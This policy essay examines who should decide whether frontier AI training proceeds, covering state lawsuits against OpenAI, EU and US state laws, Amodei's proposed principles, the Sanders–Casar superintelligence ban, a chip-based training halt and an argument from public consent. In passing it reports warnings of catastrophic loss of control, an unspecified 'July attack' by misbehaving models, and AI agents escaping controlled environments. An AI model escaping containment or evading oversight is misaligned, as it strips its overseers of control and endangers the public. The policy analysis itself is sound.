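Much of the Florida attorney general's evidence comes from people at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that he quotes Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the company's board. Christiano saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, and thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

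Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier called this a rare injunction that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed". This overstates the endorsement, since Altman had asked for limits on the whole industry. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies that apply to everyone, "not just one company". He also pointed out that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models.

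The pause ended three days after Florida filed its motion. OpenAI decided by itself that its safeguards were good enough, a decision Florida wanted an independent party to make. More than six weeks after the filing, the judge had not ruled.

Even if Florida wins, the order might not stop a training run. The state's consumer law makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that it would have force elsewhere. The Florida Attorney General's original complaint also asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". A Florida judge could probably keep ChatGPT away from children in the state, but would find it much harder to stop OpenAI from training a model in another state. OpenAI tried to move the case out of Florida's courts, but a federal judge sent it back.

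The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), from both parties, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show those models are aligned with human values. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the July attack.

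Most of the harm alleged in the lawsuits has little to do with AI self-improvement. A judge who accepted all the claims about teenagers could order OpenAI to protect them without restricting its research. Idaho comes closest to connecting the alleged harm to self-improvement, alleging that OpenAI's recklessness has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The condition that a model be shown to be aligned would also be very hard to meet, because there is no accepted way to show this, so in practice it might amount to a ban.

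State lawsuits can change how a company behaves. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* cites Meta's agreement in August to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI might well accept similar terms for ChatGPT, but it would have much more reason to fight a limit on its research.

### A judge as the decider

Courts are attractive mainly because they can bind a company against its will, which neither the White House Accord nor METR's evaluators can do. A company that defied an injunction would be in contempt and could be fined until it complied.

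A lawsuit could also establish what the companies knew about the risks, even if the nonprofits lose their bid for a freeze. If a suit survives early attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Anthropic could ask the judge to keep secret the kind of material it removed from METR's public study, but it would have a harder time withholding that material from the judge.

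Suing five companies together has another advantage, because one order binding all five would remove much of each company's fear that its rivals will continue developing AI. A joint suit also answers Pusateri's complaint about singling out one company. But the order would not bind Chinese developers, or an American company that the plaintiffs left out. A freeze that lasted for years would probably erase the American lead over China.

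Judges are also poorly placed to set the level of acceptable risk. They rule on the evidence that two opposing sides choose to present, and most have no training in machine learning. A single trial judge in San Francisco would decide for people all over the world, though higher courts could overrule the decision. When many courts can rule, the most worried one may also end up deciding for everyone. If each of the eight states' courts had an independent 10% chance of wrongly ordering a halt, and any such order could stop OpenAI's research everywhere, the chance of at least one wrongful halt would be 57%. The limited reach of state orders reduces that danger, but it also makes a justified order less useful.

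Courts are slow as well. The US government sued Meta in 2020 over its alleged monopoly in social networking and lost in November 2025, partly because the market had changed during the case. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that many observers saw a basic mismatch between the speed of such cases and the speed of the technology. A temporary injunction is supposed to solve this problem, but Florida's motion shows that even requesting one can take longer than a training pause. In an earlier attempt, in June 2023, a proposed class action asked a federal court in California to freeze OpenAI's commercial development until the company accepted an independent council and other safeguards (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*), but OpenAI went on building models.

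The suits could also make people at the companies less candid. Florida used Christiano's and Pachocki's warnings against OpenAI within weeks, and company lawyers will have noticed. Anthropic has to tell investors about serious risks even if its opponents quote the filing, but a chief scientist can choose not to publish an essay about his worries.

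## Laws and bills that would move the decision to government

A legislature can set a limit in advance and create an agency to apply it, whereas a court can rule only on the cases people bring to it. Existing laws on frontier AI in Europe and several American states leave the company to decide whether to train a model. Amodei, two members of Congress and two groups of researchers have proposed ways to change that.

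### What the existing laws demand

A law can require a company to disclose what it is doing, to let outsiders audit it, or to get permission before it acts. Only a permission requirement takes the decision away from the company.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Its strictest duties apply to general models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. A developer can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

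A company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case its tests have missed some of the model's abilities. The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep the model off the market or recall it.

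This standard covers training and use as well as release. But the company chooses the tiers, compares its models with them and judges whether the risk is acceptable. For example, the next tier might be a model that can shut down a power grid unaided. A model that can complete most of such an attack would still be below that tier, and the company could continue if it judged its safety margin wide enough.

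Before release, the company does have to send a detailed justification of its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the conditions under which that justification would fail and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also cover how the company has used the model to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using AI. The AI Office can therefore learn about a feedback loop like the one METR measured, but the full report isn't due until the company is ready to put the model on the market. After release, the code normally requires the company to give independent evaluators free access to the model, and the company usually can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

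The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what officials can do under the Act if they disagree with a company. The Commission may request safeguards when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request. The article doesn't mention training runs. The Commission could argue that pausing one is a safeguard, but a company would have good grounds to contest that.

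American states have relied on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) groups both with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. METR (2025) has drafted a template framework that draws on both SB 53 and the European code, so a developer can use one document to meet many of the requirements of both.

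| Law | What it mainly demands | Decisions it touches | Can an official stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Risk assessment, disclosure to the AI Office, some outside testing | Training, use and release, with the company as judge | No express power; officials can act against a model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Release and internal use | No |
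| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Mainly release, and incidents afterwards | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure, by Amodei's description | Safety procedures, tests and incidents | Not by that description |

Amodei supported the three state laws and gives a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and regulators often know too little to make good decisions about a complicated technology. A strict law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would supply the evidence for a better law later. By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived and it was time for binding rules.

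No federal statute gives the government this decision. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House Accord that followed in September is also voluntary.

### Amodei's five principles

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in his November essay:

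1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among others. The government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
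3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would limit how soon a much more capable model could help to improve its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes this as safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further.

The power to block training is the most important change because no existing law provides it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and that process would presumably give a company reasons it could challenge. But the accounts of his plan include no figure for an "unacceptable" risk. Before a training run began, the agency would have to compare a forecast of the run's risk with an undefined limit, so its decisions would depend heavily on who its members were.

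He argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defects can endanger everyone, as one of the five flu laboratories could.

Critics who want stricter rules doubt both the plan and Anthropic's commitment to it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that officials can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a future model will be able to do. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strong against a regulator that must prove danger before blocking a run, but weaker against one that may refuse permission until the company proves safety, because uncertainty would then be a reason to refuse. Amodei's wording, which lets the government block what presents an unacceptable risk, seems closer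 to requiring the regulator to prove danger.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating" beyond today's rate. That criticism may be unfair, because the fifth principle is supposed to prevent this, but Amodei has not specified a rate.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but thinks Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill it has supported was an October draft, written by the industry, that would have overridden some state AI laws and allowed the government to block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock understands that people at Anthropic now call their support a mistake, but he does not find this explanation plausible. Amodei has since promised to make legislation on the five principles one of his top priorities,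 with states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Bullock suggests writing that bill and asking Anthropic to take a public position on it. This would test the company's sincerity better than another essay, and would do the company no harm if Amodei means what he wrote.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence outright. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. His earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026), would have slowed the industry indirectly by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

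The sponsors announced the new bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its two main parts. The first would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. The second would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

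The sponsors' documents define superintelligence differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might qualify. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* requires a system to exceed people across most domains, and Stan describes the bill's text similarly. Under either definition, a system that could disempower humanity also counts.

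Both the comparison with people and the test for disempowerment are hard to apply. A developer can't be sure before training which tasks a model will do better than people, and nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. A cautious company facing prison terms would stay far below the limit, as the sponsors may intend, but a less cautious one could exceed it and claim that it had not expected to.

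The pause has a much clearer trigger, because operations can be counted before a run begins, but the threshold is low. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a modest rate for recent hardware, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. OpenAI probably used more chips than that for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the run would have used at least 40 times the threshold. The pause would therefore stop runs at the frontier and many far behind it.

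The length of the pause would depend on the president, who would appoint the department's leaders. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted AI to advance quickly could fill them in a few months with people who would write weak rules. The bill would give the decision to a public body without ensuring that the body was any more cautious than the companies.

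The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the bill as holding companies to their own promises. Meta once said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic also promised in 2023 to pause. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. OpenAI's pauses in August and September, most of which came after the office's statement, are some evidence against that, though OpenAI itself decided when to end them.

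Other bills in Congress would demand less. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore them. Another bill, according to the tracking site LegisTrack, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme for seven years and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This is closer to a compulsory audit and would give the government evidence it now gets only if companies cooperate.

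### A statement about consent and a plan for chips

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code, which lets a company rely on its own judgement of the risk.

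The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, as biologists have done with mirror life. It also separates the scientific question of whether the work is safe from the public's question of whether to do it. But it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public supports the work. If 90% of researchers thought superintelligence safe and 10% expected it to kill everyone, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus.

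In an October 2026 working paper that deals mainly with enforcement, more than two dozen researchers proposed using chip design to halt the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to the science magazine Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed to train new ones. People could keep using today's AI, but neither humans nor AIs could practically train a successor on the new chips.

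Governments would also have to find and register most of the existing training chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian thinks the scale of frontier training makes this feasible. Hiding 100,000 chips for months is difficult, and such expensive equipment generates many sales and tax records. One Dutch company makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and one German company makes the mirrors in those machines, so a few governments could control the supply of new chips. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

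The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. That would put them in the same position as the two companies that would both rather slow down, except that inspectors check chips instead of training records. The tools for checking are still in development, and Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

Better training methods could also weaken the halt. Rodriguez compares a limit on computing to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. If the number of chips needed for a given model fell by half every year, a model that took 100,000 chips at the start of the halt would take about 100 after ten years, few enough that inspectors could miss them. The true rate might be lower, because researchers who can't train large models can't easily test new methods on them,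 but inspections would still have to become stricter over time.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Training, internal deployment or release of a new frontier model | A government agency | The agency can block the step |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | Congress, then a new department through charters | Prison and the "corporate death penalty" |
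| Sanders and Casar's ban | A system that exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity | Congress, permanently | The same penalties, and supervised destruction of the system |
| October 2025 statement | Any development of superintelligence | Nobody named | None |
| Chip-based halt | The United States and China both want to pause and can verify it | The two governments, with others in the chip supply chain | No new training chips, and checks on existing ones |

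### The argument from consent

These proposals differ in almost every detail, but all except the chip plan are based on the idea that a company has no right to risk other people's lives.

1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to some risk of death or irreversible harm.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to bear that risk.
3. Nobody may impose a serious risk on others unless they agree, or someone entitled to act for them does.
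4. A company is not entitled to act for them.
5. A public body that answers to them is.
6. So a public body must decide whether the work continues.

The companies can hardly deny the risk, since their own leaders have described it to investors and to the United Nations. Choosing to use a chatbot is not agreeing to the training of its successor, though the companies might argue that people accept the risk by using AI. People who have never used a chatbot would be in the same danger.

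The claim that nobody may impose a risk on others without their agreement is too broad unless it is limited to serious risks. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians without asking them. Society tolerates this partly because each driver's risk is small and partly because legislatures, acting for people who can't all be asked, have set speed limits and licensing rules. Several estimates of the risk from AI are in the percent range, and no government would license a driver with that high a chance of killing everyone in town.

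Anthropic's legal form makes its directors weigh the interests of everyone the company materially affects, but that doesn't give them authority over those people. A surgeon who wants only what is best for a patient still needs permission to operate. The public also can't dismiss Anthropic's directors if they weigh its interests badly.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a public body can agree for everyone. If 60% of voters accept a risk, the other 40% have not consented to it, and children and future generations have no vote. Real consent to a risk that falls on everyone is therefore impossible. A legislature can offer only a fair procedure, in which the people affected may argue, vote and remove those who decided. No company offers that much, and it is enough to support the conclusion if "agreement" means a fair public decision rather than consent from everyone.

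The conclusion is about who decides and doesn't imply that the work should stop. Someone with a fatal disease that AI might help cure has not agreed to a ten-year halt either. A legislature could hear from both that patient and the people who fear extinction, then allow the work to continue, as Cambridge's council did with recombinant DNA on the advice of its citizens' board.

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if Congress approved a dangerous training run, the other 96% of the people at risk would have had no vote. By the argument's own reasoning, that approval would be inadequate. An agreement between the United States and China would represent only about a fifth of humanity, even if the Chinese government spoke for its people. This is a serious objection to letting one country approve the work. It matters less when a country refuses, because refusal does not expose foreigners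 to the catastrophe, though it may delay benefits they want. The argument therefore best supports giving several governments a veto. The Netherlands and Germany already have something like a veto through their role in the chip supply chain.

If the companies captured the regulator, they would still make the decision in practice, but the public would worry less because an agency had approved it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, says it is important to have AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies". It would also help if the agency had to publish its reasons and outsiders could challenge its approvals in court. The risk of capture is a reason to design the agency carefully, but only a weak reason to leave the decision with the companies, because a fully captured regulator would at worst decide as they would have and give the public false reassurance.

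The October draft that Bullock describes shows that incumbents are already writing the rules. Large companies can use rules to burden smaller rivals or to limit what the government may do to the companies themselves. By his account, the draft did the second. Amodei's principles would bind Anthropic more tightly than current law, which counts in their favour, but a legislature should still get its definitions from people who don't sell AI.

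**Foreign rivals.** If American companies stop and Chinese companies continue, Americans may still bear a risk that their government refused. This affects what a government should decide more than whether it should decide. Amodei would combine regulation at home with controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for model weights. He would also crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. If those measures kept China six to 12 months behind, the United States could pause for a few months and stay ahead, but a ten-year halt would need China's agreement.

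### What the public wants

If fair public decisions are supposed to replace consent, public opinion matters. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Legislators can't infer from this which policy people want, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want Amodei's waiting period, Sanders's ban or just fewer chatbots in schools.

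The Future of Life Institute published a more specific poll with its October 2025 statement. In it, 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would wait for proof and people who would never allow superhuman AI, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban. The phrase "proven safe" also makes waiting sound sensible, and a question that mentioned medical benefits or China would probably have found less support for waiting. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the result. Even so, different wording would be unlikely to turn the 5% into a majority.

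Elections give a rougher measure because people vote on many issues at once. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks voters in the November 2026 midterms showed that they were "unhappy about AI".

### Where governments stand

President Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI development. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements, and in September he announced plans for an "AI Force" and an official to lead federal AI policy. If the AI Futures Project is right that the government could already impose a slowdown, there is no limit both because no law requires one and because the president has chosen not to set one.

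Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said AI will be a top priority. Parthasarathy expects Democrats to focus on national security and on AI that could hack banks and governments. These topics are closer to the testing in Amodei's second principle than to a ban on superintelligence.

Cohen predicts that the administration will veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so many Republicans would have to join. He thinks a bipartisan approach is possible, though still unlikely, if Republicans begin to move away from Trump's MAGA movement. Parthasarathy is more hopeful, because Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction". Some evidence supports her view. In September, ten House members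 from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills after AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but companies give it access voluntarily and it can't block a release.

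China already controls the release of some AI. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who are concerned largely with political content. This is a form of permission, but it covers public services, not training runs. Nautilus reports that both China and the United States have refused to slow AI through regulation. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Neither the channel nor the talks limits training. The channel could still be useful practice for the much harder task of letting each country check the other's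 chips.
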